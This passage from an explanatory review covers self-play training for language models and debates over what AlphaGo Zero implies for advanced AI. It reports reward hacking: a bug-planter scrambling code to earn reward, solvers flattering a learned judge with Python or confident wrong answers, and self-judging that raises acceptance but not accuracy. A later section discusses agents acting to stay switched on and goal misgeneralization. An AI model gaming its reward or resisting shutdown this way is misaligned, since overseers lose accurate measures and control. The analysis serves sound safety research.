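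When the instructions only asked for bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, which taught the solver little. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining this with reversals of past changes to the project worked best. Rewarding the bug-planter for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any valid bug. Training only on bugs from an earlier run worked less well than continuing to create new ones. As in Absolute Zero, a supply of new, checkable tasks seems to have mattered more than a precise reward for difficulty.

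Wei and colleagues also explain how a very capable bug-planter could earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing. It could add code that fails at random and then scramble the whole project so that nobody can find the fault. Or it could keep using one kind of task and adjust only the difficulty, such as by making multiplication problems longer as the solver improves. More self-play is therefore not always better here, even in principle, although they did not report either strategy in their experiments. They advise basing the bugs on varied real code and keeping the bug-planter close to its original instructions.

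Later systems for software repair use more outside guidance. *SWE-growth* (2026) chooses training tasks by how far a teacher model outperforms the student on them. It also describes Anchored Self-Play, which uses reference examples to keep artificial bugs realistic, and Socratic-SWE, which favours tasks whose effect on the model resembles that of a trusted set of problems.

### Self-play from random weights

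All of these systems start from language models trained on huge amounts of human text and code. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two networks that have random weights, as AlphaZero's did. A generator writes short programs, and a learner tries to predict each byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the programs' output.

The programs use a tiny language whose instructions move along a tape of numbers, change them, repeat steps, and read or print values. Any string of instructions runs without an error, so even a random generator produces working programs. In principle, the language can express any computation.

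Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a generator can make output arbitrarily hard by adding random bytes. Their final reward for a program with output y, in round e of training, is

r = | ⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_{e/2} − θ_e)⟩ |

L is the learner's prediction error, and its gradient ∇L(y) determines how training on y would change the learner's weights. The difference θ_{e/2} − θ_e measures how the weights have moved since the midpoint of training so far, and P adjusts for the step size of each weight. The reward is high when training on the new output would change the weights along the same line as their recent movement. Output that the learner already predicts well produces almost no gradient, and random bytes produce gradients with no consistent direction, so both should receive little reward.

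The generator soon found recognisable patterns. It produced the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while 164 million randomly chosen programs produced none. The learner also became better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had trained on none of them. Its error fell with the amount of computation C roughly as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where E is the error that remains however much computation the system uses, A is a constant and α sets the speed of improvement. The speed was comparable to that of models trained directly on natural data.

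A learner trained on random programs in the same language improved much more slowly, so the adaptive generator contributed to the gain. Another learner, trained on artificial grammars designed by people, did better than the self-play learner on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. Self-play seems to have taught general habits of prediction, such as copying and noticing repetition. Given enough examples in its input, the self-play learner could also reverse strings and add numbers without further training.

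This is stronger evidence of learning without human data than Absolute Zero's, but the networks were very small, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, though they never trained the networks on that data. A similar speed of improvement also does not mean a similar level of skill. Practice on abstract programs cannot teach a model facts such as the capital of France, so the researchers present the method as a possible supplement to natural data.

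### What AI developers have disclosed

Liu, Yu and colleagues cite press reports that major AI labs have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments and that start-ups have raised over $100 million to supply them. These figures reflect overall demand for environments and don't measure how many of them models write for themselves.

Some developers have published more specific accounts, which Liu, Yu and colleagues also summarise. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent based on Gemini, learned new skills in virtual worlds by practising with tasks and rewards that other models had generated. Genie 3, also a model, generated some of those worlds. Separate models set the tasks, acted, scored the results and built the worlds, so SIMA 2 did not write its own environments as SPADE does.

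NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal project used models to create command-line practice tasks. Training on the resulting examples raised a 32B Qwen3 model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%. This is good evidence that model-written tasks can be useful, but it is not self-play, because the model learned by imitating recorded solutions and the task-writer did not improve along with it.

Meta's work on software bugs is closer to self-play because one model learns both roles. But it was an experiment on a model Meta had released for research, and the paper doesn't report that the company used the method in a commercial product. None of these accounts describes a widely used general-purpose model that learned in environments it wrote for itself, so we can't tell from them how much of the recent progress in such models came from this kind of self-play.

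## SPIRAL, Language Self-Play and contests in language

The proposer in Absolute Zero or SPADE chooses what the solver practises but doesn't have to beat it. Two systems from 2025, SPIRAL and Language Self-Play, return to training against an opponent. In SPIRAL, a language model plays simple games against itself, and the rules decide who wins. In Language Self-Play, one role writes hard instructions, the other answers them, and a learned judge (a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores the answers. SPIRAL produced larger and better-supported gains, though these may come more from pretraining than from the games. Contests with a learned judge have a more basic problem, because the judge can reward answers that only look good.

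### Three small games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three zero-sum games for two players:

- Tic-tac-toe.
- Kuhn poker, which has only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and the third stays hidden. The players bet, call or fold, and the higher card wins if nobody folds.
- Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. The goods have different values to each player, so both can gain from a trade, but only one can win the game.

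On each turn, the model reads a description of the game, writes out its reasoning and then states a move. The same model plays both sides. At the end, the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. SPIRAL doesn't use search, so the model can learn only from the results of its games.

### A separate baseline for each role

SPIRAL compares each result with a running average, called a baseline. It keeps a separate baseline b for each role p in each game G, and updates it after every game with that role's result R:

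b_{G,p} ← 0.95 b_{G,p} + 0.05 R_p

A_{G,p} = R_p − b_{G,p}

Here A is how much the result counts for or against the responses. At the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player won roughly 62% of games. If the first player wins 62% and loses the rest, the baselines settle near +0.24 for the first player and −0.24 for the second.

| Result | Without baselines | With baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Win as first player | +1 | +0.76 |
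| Loss as first player | −1 | −1.24 |
| Win as second player | +1 | +1.24 |
| Loss as second player | −1 | −0.76 |

With baselines, a win from the harder side counts for more. Without them, training makes the first player's responses more likely on average just because that player moved first, and makes the second player's less likely. These effects cancel out over enough games, but until then they add noise to the weights that both roles share.

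When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet", and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, it still wrote more than 1,000 characters per response and kept improving. The researchers attribute the collapse to the noise, and the updates did become erratic beforehand. The games probably did little to prevent the collapse, since a player can do fairly well at Kuhn poker without writing out an argument.

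### Gains on tests outside the games

The researchers then gave the models eight tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. The models had not trained on any of these problems. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
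|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Doubling the number of games to imitate did not help. Self-play still beat imitation on the 4B model when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

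Training against fixed opponents worked much worse than self-play. The 4B model started at 34.0 and averaged 43.4 after playing only Kuhn poker against itself. It scored 33.4 after training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 after training against Mistral Small 3.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits. Their evidence is that its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, but a model that was improving in general would also win more often. A poor match in difficulty can't fully explain the results of fixed-opponent training either, because the model was winning 37.5% of games by step 128 of 400, which should have given it plenty to learn from. Self-play also has the advantage in this comparison that the model can learn from both players' moves.

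### Transferred skill or better use of pretraining

Kuhn poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points the 4B model gained from all three games. The strategy of a three-card game seems unlikely to help much with competition mathematics. Perhaps the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the games taught it to use that knowledge by working step by step, considering each case and finishing with a clear answer.

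Several results fit this explanation. Before training, the 4B model did worse than random play against Gemini 2.0 Flash in both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. SPIRAL's first games lasted only 1.7 moves on average, although a win in tic-tac-toe takes at least five. Many of those games probably ended because the model gave an illegal or unreadable move, so part of the early progress was learning to respond properly. Models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained only one or two points.

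Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised the 4B model to 46.0, slightly more than SPIRAL did. Using SPIRAL before the mathematics training gave 46.5, and using it afterwards gave 47.9. These small gains from combining the two suggest that games and mathematics problems taught overlapping skills.

Models trained against fixed opponents also learned the rules and the required format, yet their test scores didn't improve. This is the best evidence that learning the rules and format doesn't by itself explain SPIRAL's gains. Skill also carried over to harder versions of the games. In poker with five cards instead of three, the SPIRAL model won 50.1% of its games, compared with 28.6% for the model trained by imitation.

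Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for habits of reasoning that their model used in both poker and mathematics. Late in training, their model analysed separate cases in 72% of its poker games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. These similar percentages don't show that the habit came from poker, since training on mathematics might also have produced it. In *Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up on transfer from games, training on several games gave the best result on six of nine tests, but this doesn't show where the gains come from either.

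Three controls would help:

- Give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem, as Chae and colleagues did with Absolute Zero.
- Train a copy with a reward for any legal move, whoever wins. If its mathematics improves as much, the contest was not essential.
- Train copies of one model on games, mathematics and code, then give them all the same unfamiliar test. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses this design with Qwen3.5-4B and a shared set of reasoning puzzles, though its mathematics training used only 100 problems.

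Until such controls have been run, better use of what the model learned in pretraining is the more likely explanation for most of the gain in mathematics. The improvement in related games looks more like skill transferred from the training games.

### Adversarial Taboo

An earlier system used Adversarial Taboo, a game that depends more on language. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender loses by doing so or by guessing the word wrong, and wins by announcing a correct guess. A program can decide the winner by checking the text for the word.

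In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) first had LLaMA-2-7B imitate GPT-4's games because the model could not follow the rules reliably. They then trained it on its own winning games, mixed with general instructions and answers. Its overall score on a set of mostly reasoning tests rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation, 51.7 after one round of self-play and 52.6 after three.

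More training on the general instructions, without self-play, gave a score of 51.2. The game therefore added only about half a point in the first round and at most 1.4 points in all. Self-play in 20 Questions and Guess My City, which are word games without an adversary, left the model slightly below its starting score. Cheng and colleagues credit the competition in Taboo for the difference, but also note that Guess My City covers a narrower range of topics.

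### The two rewards in Language Self-Play

Language Self-Play drops the fixed rules. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters plays both roles. The proposer writes an instruction q, such as a question or a writing task. The solver writes several answers, and the judge gives each answer a a score R(q, a). V(q) is the average score for that instruction, and V̄ is the average over all the instructions in a batch. The rewards, measured from these averages, are

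solver: R(q, a) − V(q)

proposer: V̄ − V(q)

If two instructions have average scores of 0.8 and 0.2, their mean, V̄, is 0.5. The proposer gets −0.3 for the easier instruction and +0.3 for the harder one.

Nonsense is also hard to answer well, so the proposer can earn a high reward by writing it. A penalty for drifting from the original model was meant to prevent this, but some runs still ended in nonsense. With one early judge, the solver began answering most instructions in Python, even when code clearly didn't help, because that judge gave Python answers high scores.

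The remedy was to add a second score, for quality. The original model reads the instruction and the answer and gives one point for each of seven criteria they meet, such as a clear instruction or a useful answer. The solver's reward becomes R + R_Q, where R_Q is the quality score. The proposer's becomes V_Q − V, where V_Q is the average quality score for the instruction. The next table shows the effect with invented scores, before the batch average is subtracted.

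| Instruction | Judge's score, V | Quality, V_Q | Proposer's reward without quality | With quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clear but hard | 1 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Clear and easy | 3 | 7 | −3 | 4 |

With the quality score, the highest reward goes to clear but hard instructions instead of nonsense. The score also means the contest is no longer zero-sum, so the guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't apply. Both roles now gain from anything the scorer rates highly, so they could collude in the way Pollack and Blair described between a teacher and a student.

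### Results against ordinary training

GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. Ordinary reinforcement learning used an existing set of instructions and the same learned judge as Language Self-Play.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% |
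| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% |
| Ordinary, then self-play without the quality score | 40.0% |
| Ordinary, then self-play with the quality score | 43.1% |

These are gains, because the original model wins only about a third of comparisons with itself and ties another third. But wins could also rise because ties became rarer, and the overall figures don't separate ties from losses.

Self-play thus roughly matched ordinary training without needing any instructions from outside. Adding it after ordinary training helped by 2.2 points. The improvement was clearest on Vicuna, a set of conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on Koala, which contains typical chatbot requests. The researchers suspect that the proposer wrote too many orderly, structured instructions.

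### How an answer can win by persuading the judge

After 1,000 rounds, one of the proposer's instructions was to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a single scuba tank of air. The solver's answer described this as "highly challenging, if not impossible", then set out a design with headings, materials and battery sizes. It gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times.

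Suppose a second answer gives the correct pressure and explains in two plain sentences why the plan won't work. If the judge gives the wrong answer 0.8 because its design is detailed, and the correct answer 0.6, their average is 0.7. Subtracting that average leaves the wrong answer with +0.1 and the correct one with −0.1, so training makes answers like the wrong one more common.

The proposer won't correct this mistake. Its reward rises when the judge's scores fall, which pushes it away from subjects where the judge gives wrong answers high scores. In chess, by contrast, an opponent gains by punishing a bad move, and checkmate does not depend on how convincing the position looks.

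*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

If a is the share of correct answers, m the share of correct answers the judge rejects and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

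gap = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a judge can do the most damage when the model is usually wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it got 84% right before self-play, and the gap was only 9 points.

Even when an answer had to satisfy judges from three model families, they all accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge write its own solution before assessing the answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%. Using this method as the training reward stopped the false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly, so Zhou leaves essays and other open-ended work to future research.

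### Writing, advice and research planning

Most language-model self-play still uses tasks with checkable answers, as *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) points out. One way to extend it to other tasks is to give the judge information the solver lacks. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia page. A frozen copy of the original model reads the page, writes a list of specific criteria (a rubric) and uses it to grade the answers. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information it needs.

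These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The alternative training used about 9,000 curated tasks.

| Test | Before training | Curated tasks | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 24.9 | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| Health advice | 25.9 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Research planning | 53.9 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| Average of eight open-ended tests | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

The gains depended on preventing two shortcuts. The judge favoured long answers, so SCOPE reduces the reward for answers over a certain length. Without that penalty, the solver cut its reasoning short to make room for longer answers, and its average fell to 32.8. SCOPE also filters out tasks that have little to do with the source page. Without the filter, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks and the average fell to 37.4. Both runs looked normal for the first two of the three rounds. Freezing the proposer after the first round limited the average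 to 40.5, so training it mattered more than in Absolute Zero.

GPT-5.4 mini graded these tests and may share some of the training judge's preferences. The trained model also improved from 54.0 to 61.8 on short factual questions, where style is less likely to help. That gain is better evidence of real skill, though mainly in finding and using information. It is weaker evidence about whether the creative writing or health advice improved.

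Another approach turns the open-ended task into a game with a definite answer. In SpyRL, the system in *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), players produce texts and then vote on who holds a hidden identity. A program can check the votes, but they are useful for training only if better writing affects them in the right way. The paper tests this link in 100 games of summarising and 100 of creative writing. It also reports human comparisons of the creative writing, which are a more direct test than another model's score.

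Gains from self-play can shrink as it is repeated. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a Qwen3 model's average score on four tests levelled off after the third of six rounds. The paper's explanation is that the method it tested works as a form of imitation, which limits how much the model can improve.

### Remedies for tasks without an exact check

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) proposes several remedies and tests parts of the problem. One experiment used 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time without a rubric and 75% with one. All nine models tested improved with a rubric, but the best, GPT-OSS-120B, was still wrong 16% of the time.

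| Idea | Purpose | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics for judges | Make judges rely less on length and style | Tested on fixed answers, not in self-play training |
| Varied examples for the proposer | Produce a wider range of tasks | Tested on 1,000 generated tasks per method, not on what a solver learns |
| Generation-Evolution Pipeline | Reward unusual tasks and raise their difficulty as the solver improves | Proposed only |
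| Causality-Aware Reward Enhancement | Separate real quality from length and style | Proposed only |
| Behavioral Trustworthiness Regulation | Check reasoning steps and overconfidence | Proposed only |
| Provenance-Grounded Trust Certification | Trace training data and block suspicious sources | Proposed only |

The rubric result is encouraging but limited, because the answers in the test did not change in response to the judge. In self-play, the solver would train against the rubric and might find answers that meet every criterion without being good.

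The Generation-Evolution Pipeline makes tasks harder once the solver's success rate passes a threshold, but Yu and colleagues themselves note that open-ended tasks have no clear measure of success. The pipeline would therefore need a reliable judge before it could choose suitable tasks.

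## What AlphaGo Zero was taken to show about advanced AI

Within days of DeepMind's announcement in October 2017, researchers worried about advanced AI were arguing over what AlphaGo Zero implied. The program had gone from random moves to superhuman Go in a few days without seeing a human game. Some thought a more general AI system might improve itself in the same way, and come to pursue goals very effectively before people had much chance to steer it. Later work makes it possible to test much of this argument.

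### The argument in steps

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it selects its actions for their effect on some result. The argument from AlphaGo Zero to future AI goes roughly like this:

1. AlphaGo Zero started with a network that moved at random and learned from its own games to choose winning moves.
2. The training took days and needed no examples of human play.
3. The training loop doesn't depend on Go. It needs a way to improve on the system's present behaviour and a way to train the system to match the improvement.
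4. The loop produced a strongly goal-directed system.
5. Tasks in the real world can supply a score to learn from, as the rules of Go did.
6. Skill learned on tasks with a clear score carries over to tasks without one.
7. So weakly goal-directed AI, such as a language model that mostly answers questions, could train strongly goal-directed successors quickly and with little human input.

None of the people discussed below makes the whole argument in this form. Most of them accept some steps and reject others.

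The word "train" in the conclusion can mean supplying the data a system learns from or doing the research that produces the system. AlphaGo Zero's network supplied the moves and estimates from which it learned, but DeepMind's researchers, not the network, designed the training program. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists this as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination between agents. AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for a system learning from its own experience, not for one taking over its developers' work, though one system could do both.

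### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the speed of progress

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI could "foom", meaning improve so fast that one system outpaced the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could make an enormous difference. Hanson expected progress to depend more on accumulated knowledge and specialised components that many companies would build and sell to each other.

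Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. It discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Its design was simpler than its predecessors', and one laboratory had built it without relying on a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky's earlier case for rapid progress had relied mostly on AI improving itself, but Go programs had progressed rapidly without doing so. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against this.

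Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI, but he pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn to play Go well. If Hanson now wanted to argue that even a very fast learner can't pick up some facts about the real world quickly, Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down, because much would depend on it.

The speed of training is less impressive given the number of games it took. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, about 115 times as many. Training was quick because a simulator can run thousands of games at once, much faster than people play. A learner that had to wait for real patients to recover or bridges to age would lose this advantage. The "three days" also cover only a single training run. DeepMind had already spent years building versions that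 used human games and learned from them which parts it could leave out.

Hanson replied that the debate was about how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with the rest of the world's, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the simple, general tools that already outperform people at many narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most useful software, he argued, combines so many of these tools that managing the complexity becomes the main problem. In an earlier exchange about Go programs on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had allowed that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference, but argued that most value comes from many small ones. One big jump in Go doesn't refute that view, so Hanson could accept the argument's claims about Go and still reject extending them from clearly scored tasks to all others.

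Later events support Yudkowsky and Hanson on different points. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models in which a simple, standard network with a lot of computing power beat more specialised systems. This is better evidence against Hanson than Go was, because the language models could do many different things. Hanson had also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

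But the language models learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they don't support the idea that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge. DeepMind's lead in game-playing programs didn't last. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, is now much stronger than AlphaZero, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A simple method can produce a sudden jump in ability and still be easy for others to copy.

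### Christiano's use of the same loop

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), saw AlphaGo Zero as a possible model for safer training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is hard to write one that captures everything people care about. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match a search that uses the network itself. A more general system might learn in the same way from a slower, more careful version of its own thinking. In symbols, each version A of the system comes from the one before:

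A_{n+1} = Train( Amplify(A_n) )

In AlphaGo Zero, "Amplify" is the tree search, and "Train" means teaching the network to predict the search's results. For a system that answers questions, "Amplify" might mean splitting a hard question into easier ones, answering each and combining the answers.

Suppose a model can add only two numbers at a time. A program can add four numbers by using the model three times, once for each pair and once for the two totals. The model then trains on the program's totals, so nobody has to supply correct ones, and learns to add four numbers in one step. In the next round, three uses of the model are enough to add eight numbers, and after five rounds the model can add 64.

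Errors build up too, though. If each original addition is right 99% of the time and training copies the mistakes, the model gets 0.99⁷, or 93%, of the eight-number sums right but only 0.99⁶³, or 53%, of the 64-number sums. AlphaGo Zero is protected against this because every game ends with a result that doesn't depend on the network's evaluations. A commenter on Christiano's post made this point, and someone who replied agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general.

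R-Zero, the system that chose its answers by vote, is a partial test of the idea. Voting among ten answers is a crude way to improve on a single answer, and the solver was then trained to match the winning one. Its maths score rose at first, but the winning answers became less reliable from round to round. This tests only whether the loop increases skill, not Christiano's hope that a system that starts out close to aligned would stay that way.

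Christiano did not expect tree search to preserve alignment if someone used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world. The search can choose an action that its designers would hate because that action scores well. He thought that letting a system "think longer" might work better. But a network could still learn to match the careful answers during training and then behave differently in new situations. One commenter considered this the hardest part of the approach. Splitting up the work is also a problem because a harmful plan can consist of sub-questions that each look harmless.

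Christiano therefore accepts that the loop could work outside Go. He resists the conclusion that it must produce a system that pursues some fixed reward. He thinks the result depends on which method of improvement the system learns to imitate.

### In what sense the programs became agents

AlphaZero is goal-directed in a straightforward sense. It picks a move because its search predicts a good result, and if the opponent does something unexpected, it finds another way to win. But programmers wrote the search, so this doesn't show that training produced goal-directed behaviour. A network that had learned to look ahead without a hand-written search would be better evidence.

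Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of looking ahead in Leela's network, which had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version. They used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's move before the knight has moved.

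The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and a slightly altered version of the same position. They copied one square's numbers from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In one of the later layers, doing this to the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the squares of the two moves, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would cut 50% to 37%. A simple decoder could also predict the player's next move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

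*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seems to consider more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Jenner and colleagues had chosen difficult puzzles, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

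Looking ahead also doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and in 97% of them the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

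The network had thus learned both to look ahead and to prefer moves that are usually safe, and this preference sometimes overrode the look-ahead. A search would have put almost all its weight on the correct moves in these puzzles, so the complete program pursues a win more consistently than the network inside it.

The argument's fourth step also combines three properties that can come apart:

- **Skill at a goal.** AlphaZero has a great deal of this, though KataGo's losses show that such skill can fail in unfamiliar positions.
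- **Breadth of goals.** AlphaZero has very little. It needed a separate network for each game, and its reward in each was for winning. An instruction to let a child win would mean nothing to it. A language model can attempt thousands of different goals on request, often with much less skill at each.
- **Pursuit of a goal outside training.** Nothing in the game experiments shows this.

Suppose AlphaZero is winning a game when someone reaches for the computer's off switch. The program's only actions are legal moves, and its simulator contains only the board. The computer stays on in every continuation the search examines, so no move can score higher because it prevents a shutdown. A thousand times as much search wouldn't change that, so AlphaZero could become far more skilled without its goal extending beyond the game.

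Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a system that can run programs, send messages and edit files might be able to affect whether it stays switched on. If an interrupted task scores zero, training might reward actions that keep the system on. This is a reason for caution, but it comes from the actions available to such systems and how their tasks are scored, and AlphaGo Zero's success adds little to it. The language models that trained on their own tasks improved on some unfamiliar tests, but those tests measured correct answers, not whether the models kept pursuing a goal from one setting to another.

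### Where rewards would come from outside games

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who proposed temporal-difference learning, want AI to return to learning from experience. Their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledges that the game-playing systems never moved from simulation, where problems are closed and have one exact reward, to real problems, which have many poorly defined rewards. Language models became much more general by learning from human text, but Silver and Sutton argue that imitation is unlikely to take them beyond human ability in many important areas. Expert ratings also limit a system, because it can't discover a better strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

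They propose to use "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it. A system that designs materials could learn from the measured strength of a sample, and a language tutor from its students' exam results. To let people choose the goal, a neural network would combine the measurements into a reward:

r = f_w(the user's messages and reactions, measurements from the world)

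If the user asks to get fitter, f_w might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. The system learns to increase r, while a slower process adjusts the network's weights w based on how satisfied the user is. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker Lean. This shows that experience can greatly extend what people have supplied. But Lean's checks are exact and people supplied most of AlphaProof's problems, so it is weak evidence that the approach would work in health or teaching.

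A grounded reward, such as an exam mark, can still go wrong. Suppose a month of Spanish conversation would raise a student's mark by 10 points, and a month of drilling old exam papers would raise it by 15. Drilling therefore earns the higher reward. Because the student is pleased with the mark, the slower process that adjusts the reward leaves it unchanged, and the student discovers the mistake only when trying to order dinner in Madrid.

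Silver and Sutton answer that users can correct a bad reward gradually as its effects become clear. This is reasonable when the harm is small and easy to notice, but it works less well if the damage is hard to reverse or the system has learned to influence what users report. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act independently for long periods.

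In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of their forecast, agreeing that powerful future AI will learn by reinforcement and will in many ways resemble MuZero more than a language model. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about human welfare. One reason, given in his *Foom & Doom 2*, is that the rewards in reinforcement learning are written in code, not ordinary language. Another is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its reward during training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. He also doubts that using AI to help supervise AI will solve the problem.

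The network f_w partly answers the objection about code, since it could take the user's words into account. But f_w would also be a learned judge, and a model can learn to score well with a judge without getting better at the task, as happened in Zhou's experiment. A heart-rate monitor is harder to fool than a language model, but the network still has to set the weight given to heart rate.

Byrnes thus accepts that learning from experience could produce very capable agents, but rejects the reassuring idea that people could easily choose what those agents pursue. Silver and Sutton are more doubtful about how fast AI could improve itself. They suggest that the time needed to gain real-world experience may naturally slow this process, since a new drug still needs trials however quickly AI designs it.

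Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a different objection in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had found self-play attractive because it could train models with computing power instead of data. But he considered the traditional form, in which agents compete, too narrow, since it mainly develops skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thought the idea was being used in related methods, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work. SPIRAL's gains in mathematics after training on simple poker were probably due more to pretraining than to poker, so they do little to contradict him.

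### Whether skill spreads beyond checkable tasks

The most optimistic forecasts don't require every task to have a clear score. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a clear score for AI research would be enough. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument starts from mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024, but in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He thinks the limitation matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians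 want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can find out by trying it.

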